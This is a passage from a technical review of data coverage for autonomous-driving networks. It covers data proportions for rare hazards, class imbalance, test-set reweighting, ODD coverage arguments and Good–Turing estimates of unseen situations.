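| Proportional to p·c | 9% | 103 | 24% |
| Best division | 18% | 100 | 18% |

Dividing the data in the best proportions instead of by natural frequency cuts the error rate in the rare situation by 92% and raises it in the common one by 10%. The total changes little near the optimum, so a developer does not need the exact share. This matters because the share depends on severity, which is partly a matter of judgement. A severity of 10 instead of 100 would give the rare situation 4% of the data, and a severity of 1,000 would give it 50%.

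If b is the same for all situations, the best division of the data gives each situation a share equal to its share of the remaining risk. Developers can check whether their data meet this condition without knowing a or b. If partly hidden pedestrians cause 40% of the remaining risk but make up 1% of the data, the dataset needs more of them.

How many examples to collect and how much each should count in training are separate decisions. In this example, rare cases make up 18% of the developer's collected data so that the network learns them well, but they would account for only 9% of the risk if error rates were equal. To make training minimise risk, the developer should weight each example in proportion to p_s · c_s ÷ n_s, which makes a rare example count about half as much as a common one. Without this weighting, the network learns that emergencies are more common than they are and may brake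 unnecessarily.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula counts distinct examples, so a developer cannot reach the 18% by repeating the same few recordings.

Contrary to the assumption, training on one situation can also improve performance on another. SMIRK's detector found nearly all the simulated children after training only on adults, so it needed far less data on children than the formula would allocate. But if the network's capacity is too limited to learn every situation well, adding more emergencies to the data makes its ordinary driving worse.

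In some situations, more data does not reduce part of the error. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a strongly hidden pedestrian, whom a single type of sensor may never be able to detect. This part of the error adds a constant to q_s, which does not change the best division of the data. No choice of proportions removes the risk that the constant represents, so the developer has to add another sensor or make the car drive more slowly.

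The result still depends on how the list divides situations, though less than equal shares do. With b = 0.5, splitting a situation into eight equally likely kinds doubles its amount of data relative to the others, so the 18% is not a target for a real dataset. A more reliable conclusion is that natural frequency gives severe situations far too little data.

### Object classes

The same problem arises with objects. *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, reports that the most common of the dataset's 23 categories has about 10,000 labels for every label in the rarest. In KITTI, an older dataset, the ratio is 36 to 1.

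A dataset can have a low ratio simply because nobody labelled the rare objects, so a low ratio does not make KITTI the better dataset for rare objects. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) sets KITTI aside because it annotates only three common classes. The paper reports a ratio of 1,670 for the 18 classes it uses in nuScenes and 2,500 for Argoverse 2, which has 26 classes.

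Researchers often make a dataset look more balanced by merging or dropping classes. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) uses nuImages, a collection of still images related to nuScenes. The paper counts emergency vehicles as cars, combines debris with objects that people push or pull, and removes animals. The training set then has 202,947 cars and 3,285 trailers, the rarest remaining class, a ratio of only about 62 to 1. *DrivIng* (2026) converts 12 categories into nine nuScenes classes and then excludes animals because there are too few.

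These choices are reasonable for comparing detectors, but they make the scores poor evidence of safety. A detector that never finds an animal loses no points on a test without animals. Merging two classes does no harm if the car should respond to both in the same way, but a self-driving car should not treat an ambulance like any other car. The long-tail criteria that Xu and colleagues used for Waymo's WOD-E2E include having to pull over for an emergency vehicle.

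Merging classes can also hide failures. The standard nuScenes benchmark combines adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class, and adults dominate its score. Ma and colleagues retrained existing detectors on all 18 classes and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, scored 0.1 on children and on strollers. Even CCF, a 2026 detector that uses cameras and lidar, averages 79.8 on classes with more than 50,000 labelled objects and 9.2 on classes with fewer than 5,000.

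A detector that scores 0.1 on children may still detect them but label them as adults. Ma and colleagues consider this much less serious than missing them, and they propose a second measure that gives partial credit for it. In another test, they combined CenterPoint with cameras. The rare classes scored 29.2 with a trained image detector and 73.6 when they supplied the correct image boxes from the labels. Apparently, the lidar had located most of the rare objects, but the system had difficulty classifying them. An object's location may be enough for braking, but the car needs to know that a pedestrian is a child to anticipate that they might suddenly run.

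Rare variants within a class are harder to count. Abrecht and colleagues mention wheelchair users, who are much rarer than people on foot. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* describes attributes in nuImages that mark a person as a child or as using a wheelchair, so a team can count those groups. People carrying a mattress or a ladder need their own label. Without one, a team may have 100,000 pedestrians in its dataset and not know how many have such an unusual outline.

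 The total of about 166,000 labelled people in nuImages, which that 2023 paper also reports, says nothing about them.

### What happened when researchers changed the proportions

Sai Sudhakar and colleagues tested loss weighting on a planner based on a vision-language-action model. They gave ordinary examples a weight of 1, and gave a weight of up to 15 to examples in which the human driver soon braked or accelerated. They then rescaled the weights to average 1, so that the overall size of the loss stayed the same. With these weights, hard-braking examples can make up at most 19% of the total weight, up from 1.5%.

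Weighting alone reduced the average distance between planned and actual paths over three seconds from 0.274 to 0.264 m near traffic lights, and from 0.268 to 0.259 m elsewhere. The team also trained a version with weighting and an extra task, recognising the state of traffic lights and stop lines. This version's planned path crossed the stop line at a red light in 6.8% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the original, but it wrongly stopped at green in 3.9% of cases, up from 3.2%.

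Weighting probably contributed little to the improvement at red lights, because training with the extra task but no weighting also reached 6.8%. Wrong stops at green were slightly more common without weighting, at 4.0%, so weighting does not seem to have caused them either. Sai Sudhakar and colleagues did not test weighting alone on these measures, gave no uncertainty ranges and used only open-loop tests.

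Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDrive*, used the planning dataset and simulator nuPlan to compare two ways of oversampling, or drawing rare examples more often during training. A million of nuPlan's training samples might include 350,000 of a car standing still and one of a lane change behind another vehicle. In closed-loop tests, scored from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort, the planner scored 81.91 without oversampling. That score fell to 80.08 with oversampling by the dataset's scenario labels, and rose to 85.37 when the driven paths were sorted into 20 groups by shape and the rare groups were oversampled.

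Both methods aim for equal shares, so the difference comes from the list of groups that each one balances. The scenario labels did not match the variety of movements the planner had to learn, and oversampling by label mostly added examples of some paths that were already common. The number of groups also mattered. The score was 83.45 with five groups and barely changed beyond 20.

The gains were uneven. Scores rose from 67.78 to 76.29 for starting a left turn and from 75.14 to 80.18 for waiting for a pedestrian, but fell by about one point for changing lanes and from 86.32 to 81.24 for following another vehicle. The vehicle-following result is based on only 15 scenarios. Path shape is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a routine stop and an emergency stop for a child can follow similar paths, and a harmless U-turn follows a rare one.

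Other recent selection methods score each scene. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) adds up the rarity of the elements in a scene and corrects for the number of objects. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, argue that rare scenarios are not always valuable. They propose a weighted sum of danger, the model's uncertainty and distance from the training data. Uncertainty falls as the model learns, so the score can shift selection towards scenes where the model is still uncertain. But because the score adds these terms, a strange and harmless scene such as the grass-covered van can score highly. The risk formula instead multiplies exposure by severity, so a situation with almost no severity scores close to zero.

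Selecting data by difficulty has an older history at Waymo. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, started with more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into ten-second segments. In about half of a random sample, the recording car was the only road user moving. The researchers trained a separate model to predict from a recording whether Waymo's development planners would crash or nearly crash there in simulation. They then used its scores to choose training data for a new planner and tested that planner on 20,000 randomly chosen segments:

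| Training data | Segments with a collision | Segments with any failure |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| A tenth, shifting gradually towards hard segments | 1.25% | 2.92% |

"Any failure" includes leaving the road or the planned route. Training on ten times as much ordinary data made no measurable difference, which suggests that more examples of common situations had stopped helping. Training on the hardest tenth reduced collisions, but on easy segments the resulting planner did no better than one trained on a random tenth, and it left the road or the route more often. Starting with natural proportions and shifting gradually gave the lowest overall failure rate, but with standard errors of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, its advantage over the other selections is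 uncertain. A later Waymo paper, *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), used the same difficulty score as a stand-in for rarity, on the grounds that hard situations are generally less frequent.

Changing the proportions works less well when there are very few original examples. Ma and colleagues discuss an earlier method that repeated lidar scans containing rare objects and pasted copies of those objects into other scenes. They report that it helped with bicycles and construction vehicles but not much with debris and strollers. Their own camera detectors did better, partly because they had first been trained on larger collections of non-driving images.

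### From an enriched test set back to risk

Test sets need rare cases too. Bronstein and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 segments from the hardest 1%, of which their first set of 20,000 random segments would contain only about 200. A developer can report the result for a single category, such as the miss rate for wheelchair users, directly from a test set enriched with rare cases. But to support a claim about risk on the road, the developer has to weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs there.

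Suppose a test set has 5,000 examples of the rare situation from the earlier calculation and 5,000 of ordinary driving. The system fails on 500 of the rare examples and five of the ordinary ones. The plain failure rate is 505 ÷ 10,000, or about 5%. On the road, where the rare situation makes up 0.1% of driving, the rate would be

0.001 × 10% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.11%.

The plain figure is about 46 times too high. A test set enriched with easy cases would err in the other direction. The general correction gives each result the weight

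w_s = p_s ÷ t_s,

where t_s is the situation's share of the test set. Here a rare example has a weight of 0.002 and an ordinary one a weight of about 2. Bronstein and colleagues used the same ratio during training in some variants, to correct the loss for oversampling.

Weighting has a price. The plain failure rate has a standard error of about 4% of its value, but for the weighted rate it is about 41%, because the result now depends almost entirely on five ordinary failures. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

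n_eff = (Σ w_i)² ÷ Σ w_i²,

where the sums run over all the test examples. It is about 5,000 here. If only 100 of the 10,000 examples were ordinary driving, each would have a weight of about 100 and n_eff would fall to about 100.

Enrichment still helps when estimating risk. With a severity of 100, the rare situation accounts for 91% of the risk in this example. A natural test set of 10,000 examples would contain about ten examples of the rare situation, with one failure among them, so the risk estimate would have a standard error of about 90%. Using the enriched set and weighting it back to natural frequencies reduces the standard error to about 6%.

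That 6% holds only if the developer knows p_s exactly. If the fleet's logs contain only ten occurrences of the rare situation, chance alone gives p_s a standard error of about 32%, and the standard error of the risk rises to about 29%. Only more miles of ordinary recording can reduce the error from p_s, not further tests of the rare situation. Weighting also cannot correct for a situation missing from the test set, because there is no result to multiply.

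## What evidence would show that the known dangerous situations are covered?

If a reviewer asks whether the data cover children crossing in the rain at dusk, the developer needs to explain how that case got onto the list of known dangerous situations, how many examples the data contain and how well the network handles them. Developers usually build this argument in five steps, each of which depends on an assumption that the step cannot test.

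| Step | What the developer does | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the ODD | Lists attributes such as weather, each with a few values | The list includes every attribute that affects the network |
| Find the critical situations | Uses hazard analysis and crash records | Engineers can imagine the system's failures, or human drivers have already had similar ones |
| Set targets | States the performance and data that each situation needs | A car that meets the targets is safe enough |
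| Measure the data | Counts the examples of each situation | The labels are correct |
| Test each slice | Measures the error rate in each situation | The test encounters are independent and resemble those on the road |

### Attributes and their combinations

SMIRK's ODD follows a scheme from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, with attributes for infrastructure, operating limits, objects and environmental conditions. Engineers divide continuous quantities into ranges. For example, Borg and colleagues split the distance to the pedestrian in SMIRK's system tests into under 25 m, 25 to 50 m, and over 50 m.

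Even a short list of attributes produces more combinations than anyone can record. Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Developers therefore check smaller combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two attributes out of ten and 120 ways to choose three, so the list contains

45 × 4² = 720 pairs of values and 120 × 4³ = 7,680 triples.

A dataset has full pairwise coverage if each of the 720 pairs occurs in at least one scene. This takes only a few dozen well-chosen scenes, because every scene has a value for all ten attributes and so contains 45 pairs.

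Pairwise coverage proves that every pair of listed values appears together in at least one scene, but combinations of three can still be missing. Thirty scenes with 120 triples each contain at most 3,600 different triples, less than half of the total. For example, a dataset can include children at dusk, partly hidden children, and partly hidden adults at dusk, but no partly hidden child at dusk. Engineers took the method from conventional software, where one or two particular inputs are often enough to trigger a fault. It is much less clear that neural networks fail this way.

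Coverage also depends on the list of attributes. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measured pairwise coverage for a network that finds railway tracks in images taken from trains and trams. The images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the areas the network marked and the correct ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Real fog might have had a different effect, but the high coverage figure did not reveal this weakness. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough to count a combination as covered.

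A reviewer should check even the counting. SMIRK's system tests vary the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues report that 25 scenarios cover every pair of values. That is impossible, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list includes 21 of the 30. The pedestrian comes straight towards the car in only one scenario, which is one of the two that ended in a collision. She started running from 20 m away, and the car, travelling at 16 m/s, had barely slowed down when it hit her.

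### Finding the critical situations

Most of the million combinations are harmless, and some are impossible. To find the dangerous ones, engineers do a hazard analysis. They list the ways a function could cause harm and rate each by its severity and controllability, meaning how easily somebody could still prevent the harm.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. They rated missing a pedestrian as very high in severity but high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. They rated braking for no reason as high in severity and very low in controllability, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. The controllability rating for a missed pedestrian would not apply to an automated driving system, which has no driver to step in.

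Engineers can get from a hazard to specific situations by going through the quantities that affect the system and asking what would happen if each were larger, smaller or absent. Sahu and Carlan describe one such method, CV-HAZOP, which combines a parameter with a guide word. For example, combining "light source intensity" with "more" leads to overexposed objects. Engineers are less likely to miss a situation with this method, but they still have to think of the parameter.

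Crash records provide a check on the engineers' imagination. Borg and colleagues compared their simulated pedestrians with Swedish statistics:

| Group | Population | Pedestrian accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men aged 20 or over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women aged 20 or over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

Children and teenagers have more than their share of accidents but only about half their share of deaths, so a dataset modelled on all accidents would include a higher proportion of them than one modelled on fatal accidents. Borg and colleagues designed the dataset to resemble the fatal accidents, then raised the proportion of women to reduce possible bias.

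However, the last column describes the training, validation and test data together. The full dataset uses eight simulated figures, but the developers trained the detector on only three of them, two men and a woman. A table like this needs to describe the training data separately to support a claim about them.

Crash records also reflect the mistakes of human drivers. A self-driving car might brake for a pedestrian printed on the side of a bus, but a person is unlikely to, so a list based on crash records wouldn't include that situation. Developers also need records of failures from their own simulations and road tests.

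### From stopping at a crossing to requirements on data

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) shows how to derive data requirements from a safety goal. Gauerhof and colleagues start with the requirement that the car as a whole must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The operational design domain (ODD) is British roads in daylight and varying weather, and they assume people cross only at crossings.

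Gauerhof and colleagues say that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 50 m to stop comfortably on a damp road, so the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from that distance. They assume that comfortable braking slows the car by about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, braking takes three seconds and 25 m, which leaves 25 m, or 1.5 seconds, to detect the pedestrian and start braking, although they do not divide the distance this way. They also require the detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five and to place each one within 50 cm of their true position.

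A target at this level can be too weak. SMIRK is required to start braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and it met that requirement in both of the tests where the car hit the pedestrian. The developer therefore also has to show that braking at that moment prevents enough harm, which depends on the car's speed and brakes as well as on the network.

For the data themselves, both teams used the same four properties. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, requires developers to consider them and to state their assumptions about the operating environment:

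- *Relevance*: the data match the environment and the sensors of the finished system. AMLAS gives the example of a camera position representative of the one on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views of the road.
- *Completeness*: the data include the full range of conditions in the ODD.
- *Accuracy*: the labels are correct.
- *Balance*: no important class or feature has too few examples.

A dataset can have some of these properties and lack others. A million correctly labelled images from California would be accurate, but many would not be relevant to British crossings. A set with ten images of every kind of pedestrian might be complete and balanced but far too small to train a network.

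AMLAS, which is guidance for writing a safety case, lists 34 documents and other items of evidence for the developer to produce. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 sets out a separate life cycle for the dataset, including requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. To argue coverage, a developer should therefore write down what the data must contain before collecting them, then check the collected data against those requirements. Requirements written after collection may only describe what the team happened to record.

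### Checking a dataset against its requirements

Gauerhof and colleagues applied their requirements to JAAD, a public dataset of pedestrians recorded from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. These are some of the results:

| Property | Requirement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Types of crossing found in the UK | No pelican crossings (a British type with traffic signals) |
| Relevance | Types of pedestrian found at UK crossings | Children, but no people with disabilities and nobody with an umbrella |
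| Relevance | Camera format and position similar to the car's | Met |
| Completeness | Sufficient range of weather and light | Rain and snow, but no fog or sunset |
| Completeness | Sufficient range of distances | Most pedestrians are very close, not 50 m away |
| Completeness | Effects of known faults, such as a scratched lens | None |
| Accuracy | Every pedestrian labelled, with a box at most 10% too large | No information on how anyone checked the labels |
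| Balance | Comparable numbers for each class and feature | Not enough information about the numbers |

They conclude that JAAD, which its developers built for a different purpose, is not sufficient for this use. The exercise is still useful because each failure leads to a specific action. For example, the team could record more British crossings, or artificially cover parts of pedestrians in the images to create more partly hidden ones.

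The word "sufficient" remains a weakness because a reviewer can see that a dataset with no fog fails the requirement, but not whether 50 foggy scenes would meet it. Borg and colleagues replaced "sufficient" with stricter wording, such as "all types of pedestrians". They could check this because their simulator has a fixed catalogue of pedestrian figures. No such catalogue exists for the people of a real city, so there the requirement needs a list of types and a minimum number for each, and the developer has to justify both.

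### Counting situations automatically

The JAAD check relied on people looking at a public dataset, but a robotaxi company has far too many recordings for people to review. *SCOUT* automates the counting for 68 types of traffic conflict, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path. The types come from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving.

SCOUT, from Stanford University and the delivery-robot and self-driving company Nuro, is a small network trained on labels from a much larger vision-language model. The larger model takes a few still frames from a scene and answers yes or no for each type of conflict. It was adapted using 8,000 of an initial 10,000 labelled scenes, and then labelled another 80,000 to train SCOUT. SCOUT uses the internal representation that the car's own perception software has already computed, so it does not process the video again.

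A person needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene, the vision-language model about 69 seconds and SCOUT about 7 seconds. For 90,000 scenes, that is at least 15,000 hours of human work, compared with about 180 hours of computing for SCOUT.

The developers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts the method finds. A perfect score is 1. On 2,000 scenes, the vision-language model scored 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80. These scores measure how well the methods reproduce the original labels. The paper calls these human labels, but a largely automatic tool produced them, so any error SCOUT learned from that tool would count as correct.

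Two of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The vision-language model got all 68 labels right in 76.2% of scenes, but only 84.5% of individual labels overall. If both figures are correct, about 65% of the labels in the remaining scenes must be wrong, which seems unlikely for a model with such a high F1 score.

Labelling errors matter most for rare conflicts. Suppose a type of conflict occurs in 10 of 90,000 scenes, and an automatic labeller finds eight of them but also reports the conflict in 0.1% of the other scenes. The developer then sees a count of 98, of which 90 are false, so a gap in the data looks like an adequate sample. SCOUT's published scores are averages over broad groups of conflicts, so they cannot rule this out for a single rare type. Automatic labelling is still useful for finding candidates, because a person can check 98 scenes in two or three days.

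### How many encounters each slice needs

Once the developer has found enough examples of a situation, some of them must go into testing. Suppose the developer wants to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users. The calculation is the same as for death-free miles, with independent encounters in place of miles and a miss rate of 1% in place of the death rate. For 95% confidence, it gives

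n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so n = 299.

That number applies only if the detector misses nobody. With one miss, the developer needs 473 encounters, and with two, 628. A stricter limit requires proportionally more encounters, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters without a miss. SMIRK's limit of 7% would take only 42.

These numbers apply to each slice separately. With ten attributes of four values each, a perfectly even test set needs 16 × 299 = 4,784 encounters to include 299 examples of each of the 720 pairs of values. Covering all triples takes 19,136 encounters, and covering all full combinations takes about 314 million. Real driving is far from even, so rare pairs take many more encounters. If two values each occur in 1% of encounters, independently of each other, the pair occurs once in 10,000, and collecting 299 examples of it takes about 3 million encounters.

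When a developer tests many pairs, some can pass by luck. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in each of the 720 pairs, about 36 would still pass the test. To have 95% confidence in all 720 claims together, the developer can divide the allowed 5% chance of error among them, which raises the requirement from 299 to 953 encounters per pair.

A developer therefore has to choose a limited number of slices from the hazard analysis and accept weaker evidence about the rest. It helps to choose them before seeing the results, because a team that looks through thousands of slices afterwards will find some that look good or bad by chance.

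### Why frames are not encounters

A camera that takes ten images per second records 50 images of a pedestrian in five seconds. Because these images are nearly identical, a detector that misses the person in one is more likely to miss them in the next. The usual correction for such groups is

n_eff = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of images, m the number in each encounter and ρ the correlation between errors within an encounter. If ρ is 0, every image counts in full. If ρ is 1, each encounter counts once, however long it lasts.

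SMIRK's final test set contains 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 simulated runs, or about 110 images per run. If the correlation between images from the same run is ρ = 0.5, the set provides about as much information as 3,700 independent images. Even this estimate is too high, because the runs follow a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances and show only three figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

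The test set has nearly 70,000 images each of men and women, but the only adult man is a construction worker and the only woman is a businesswoman. As evidence about men in general, the images of him are close to a sample of one. With its safety cage, the detector missed 2,600 images in the slice for male pedestrians, or 3.8%, and 87 in the slice for female pedestrians, or 0.13%. Without the cage, it missed 54 images of the man and 74 of the woman. The construction worker accounts for 92% of all the extra misses that the cage caused. The training data contained no construction workers, so his clothing is a more likely explanation than his sex.

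The definition of a slice also matters, because its name can suggest situations it doesn't cover. SMIRK's slice of partly hidden pedestrians, which had the worst results, consists of people whose outline touches the edge of the image as they enter or leave the camera's view. The ODD contains no parked cars, so a developer could not use this result as evidence about children emerging from between them.

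### Results by size and occlusion

Gauerhof and colleagues tested their crossing detector on JAAD and divided the pedestrians by height in the image and by how much of them was hidden. They used the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of settings, from those that allow few false alarms to those that allow many. It was 29.03% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. The slices differ widely:

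| Height in the image | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 pixels | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 pixels | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

The pedestrians who look smallest in the image are generally the farthest away, and the car has to detect them early enough to stop comfortably. The detector also misses them most often, and an average dominated by people close to the car would hide this.

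The same study shows how a slice can mislead when its examples have too much in common. In snow, the miss rate for the smallest fully visible pedestrians was 39.30%, lower than the overall 46.78%. This is weak evidence that snow helps, because the recordings come from five locations, mostly from one, and show snow on the ground but none falling. Dark coats may have been easier to detect against a white background, or the snowy streets may have been simpler in other ways. Gauerhof and colleagues say they would need data from other places to assess whether the detector works throughout the ODD.

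### Why covered inputs do not guarantee correct behaviour

The main objection to coverage arguments is that they concern the training data, whereas safety depends on what the car does. The planners that drove into vehicles they had already detected are an example. Even if a dataset contains many correctly labelled examples of every listed combination, the network may not have learned from them. Slice tests answer part of this objection because they measure the network's output, but only for a finite set of inputs, and a network can respond differently to two images that look alike to a person.

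Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), accept the objection and make the missing step explicit. They describe the network's task as a contract. If an input i meets the stated assumptions A, the output M(i) of the network must meet a guarantee G, such as finding every pedestrian who is no more than half hidden. A developer then reasons as follows:

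If the test score E(s) exceeds a target T, then for inputs that meet A, the probability that the output meets G exceeds the required level c.

The first half concerns the test set s, and the second half concerns everything the car may meet under the assumptions. A good score does not by itself justify the step between them. Burton and colleagues therefore ask for a separate confidence argument, which has to support four claims:

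- The test set can reveal the faults that would violate the requirement.
- It is representative of the conditions the car will meet.
- The measured score is related to the performance that safety requires.
- The result extends to the rest of the input, even where nobody knows what causes the failures.

They also ran an experiment to see whether a standard test of partly hidden pedestrians could support such claims. They trained a detector on CityPersons, a dataset of pedestrians in cities, and looked for units in the network that respond mainly to the lower half of the body. The ten units they list responded to 80% to 85% of the pedestrians in 383 images from Munich. When the researchers masked the lower half of each pedestrian, the same units responded to 5% to 25%.

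The network had therefore learned features tied to particular parts of the body. A test set with many partly hidden pedestrians might still show mostly people whose legs are visible, and the overall miss rate would not reveal a dependence on legs. The developer should test people hidden from the waist down and people hidden from the waist up separately. The experiment does not show that this network fails when legs are hidden. The researchers chose units because they responded to the lower body, so a drop was to be expected, and they report no miss rates for the masked images. In their example picture, the detector still finds a woman whose lower half they masked.

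Sahu and Carlan address the first of the four claims by looking for failures. They consider a new test example good if it lowers measured performance. For a network that recognises stop signs, artificial snow raised the miss rate from 3.33% to 32.6%. This is a productive way to find faults, but it weakens the claim that the test set is representative. A developer therefore also needs a representative test set, or has to weight the results to match how often each situation occurs in real driving.

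No single kind of evidence can support all four claims, so developers combine several. They measure error rates on each slice and test for known weaknesses of neural networks by adding blur, noise or small colour changes. They also document their development measures, including data checks, and test the monitors that will detect unfamiliar input on the road. A weakness in one kind of evidence may then matter less because another covers it.

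Each measure needs its own evidence, covering side effects as well as benefits. SMIRK's cage rejected every geometric shape that the detector had mistaken for a person in the final test. It also caused 2,762 extra misses within 50 m, mostly of the construction worker. If Borg and colleagues had reported only the rejected shapes, the cage would have appeared to have no downside.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps less when they share a gap. A developer might measure the miss rate on a set of images, then add noise and blur to the same images to test robustness. If the images contain no wheelchair users, neither test measures how well the system detects wheelchair users.

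## How can the situations that nobody listed be estimated?

A team that has tested every slice on its list still does not know how often its cars will meet a situation that is not on the list. It can estimate this from how often the recorded situations repeat, without knowing what the missing ones are. If many situations occur exactly once in the data, there are probably other rare situations that the data do not yet include.

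The quantity to estimate is the *missing mass*, the probability that the next event is of a kind absent from the data. An event here is one encounter, such as a single cut-in, and a kind is the category to which the developer assigns it. If kind j has probability p_j, the missing mass after n events is

M = Σ p_j, summed over every kind j that did not occur in those n events.

The combined probability of the unseen kinds of situation is different from the number of unseen kinds. Ten thousand very rare kinds can together be less likely than a single more common one.

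Alan Turing and I. J. Good studied the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate, which Good published in 1953, is

M ≈ N₁ ÷ n,

where N₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. To see why it works, remove one event from the dataset and check whether another event of the same kind remains. None remains if the removed event was the only one of its kind, which is true of N₁ of the n events. N₁ ÷ n is therefore the share of events that would have been surprises to someone who had seen all the others. The estimate is slightly too high on average because this person has seen n − 1 events instead of n, but *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

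Suppose a developer has 50,000 recorded events, in which 60 kinds occur once, 30 twice and 20 three times. The missing mass is about 60 ÷ 50,000 = 0.12%. A fleet that meets one million such events a week would then meet about 1,200 events of kinds not in the data.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ n, where N₂ is the number of kinds that occurred twice. Here it is 0.022 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from about 770 to 1,630 events a week. The relative error is largest when N₁ is small, which is also when the dataset looks most complete. If only one kind had occurred exactly once, a second such kind would double the estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can keep the relative error small for every possible distribution of kinds, however much data there is.

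A network is unlikely to have learned a kind of situation from one example, so a developer may also want to include kinds with too few examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a preprint about small sensing devices rather than cars, extends the estimate to kinds with fewer examples than a chosen threshold. By Good and Turing's reasoning, the kinds that occurred once have a combined probability of about 2N₂ ÷ n, and those that occurred twice about 3N₃ ÷ n. In the example, both come to 0.12%. Adding the missing mass, also 0.12%, gives a probability of 0.36% that the next event is of a kind with fewer than three examples.

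### The coupon collector's problem

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) ask how many events a team must record before it can stop looking for new kinds. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many random football stickers a child must buy to complete the album.

The team first calculates each known kind's share of the events it has recorded. It then adds a hypothetical undiscovered kind with probability p_new and scales the others down so that the total is still 1. A computer draws kinds at random with these probabilities until each has appeared, and repeats this many times. Let S be the number of draws that is enough to produce every kind in 99% of the repetitions. If the team has recorded more than S events and has found no new kind, Hauer and colleagues consider the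 list complete for kinds with a probability of at least p_new.

One of their examples uses an invented set of 45 kinds of motorway scenario, with 50,000 recorded events. For p_new = 0.0001, the simulation gives S = 46,561, so the list passes. For p_new = 0.00001, S is 512,982, so the team has to keep recording.

The rarest known kind in this example makes up 0.3% of events, so the hypothetical kind almost always appears last. The answer then follows from the formula for death-free miles:

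S ≈ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p_new).

This gives about 46,050 for the first threshold and 460,500 for the second. Hauer and colleagues' figure for the second is 11% higher, and they do not explain why. Two of their other examples give about 459,000 and 461,000 at the same threshold. The higher figure does not reduce safety, because it only leads the team to collect more data.

Hauer and colleagues conclude that "with a probability of 99%" no new kind of situation above the threshold exists. Their calculation shows that if such a kind existed, the team would have had a 99% chance of seeing it. This is slightly different, because the probability that one exists also depends on how likely it was before anyone looked.

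The threshold also applies to each missing kind separately, not to their combined probability. Suppose that 1,000 rare kinds each have a probability of 0.00001. After 50,000 events, about 607 of them are still unseen, with a combined probability of 0.6%. Every missing kind has a probability below 0.0001, yet about one in 165 new events will be of a missing kind. About 303 of the rare kinds would have occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the combined probability would be 303 ÷ 50,000, which is also 0.6%.

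### Why a flattening curve can mislead

A team can also plot the number of different kinds of situation found so far against the distance driven. This discovery curve rises steeply at first, then flattens as most events repeat earlier ones. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, describe a version by Hartjen and colleagues (2020) that counts the different sequences of manoeuvres by other road users. De Gelder and colleagues object that this count cannot be turned into a percentage, because nobody knows the total number of sequences.

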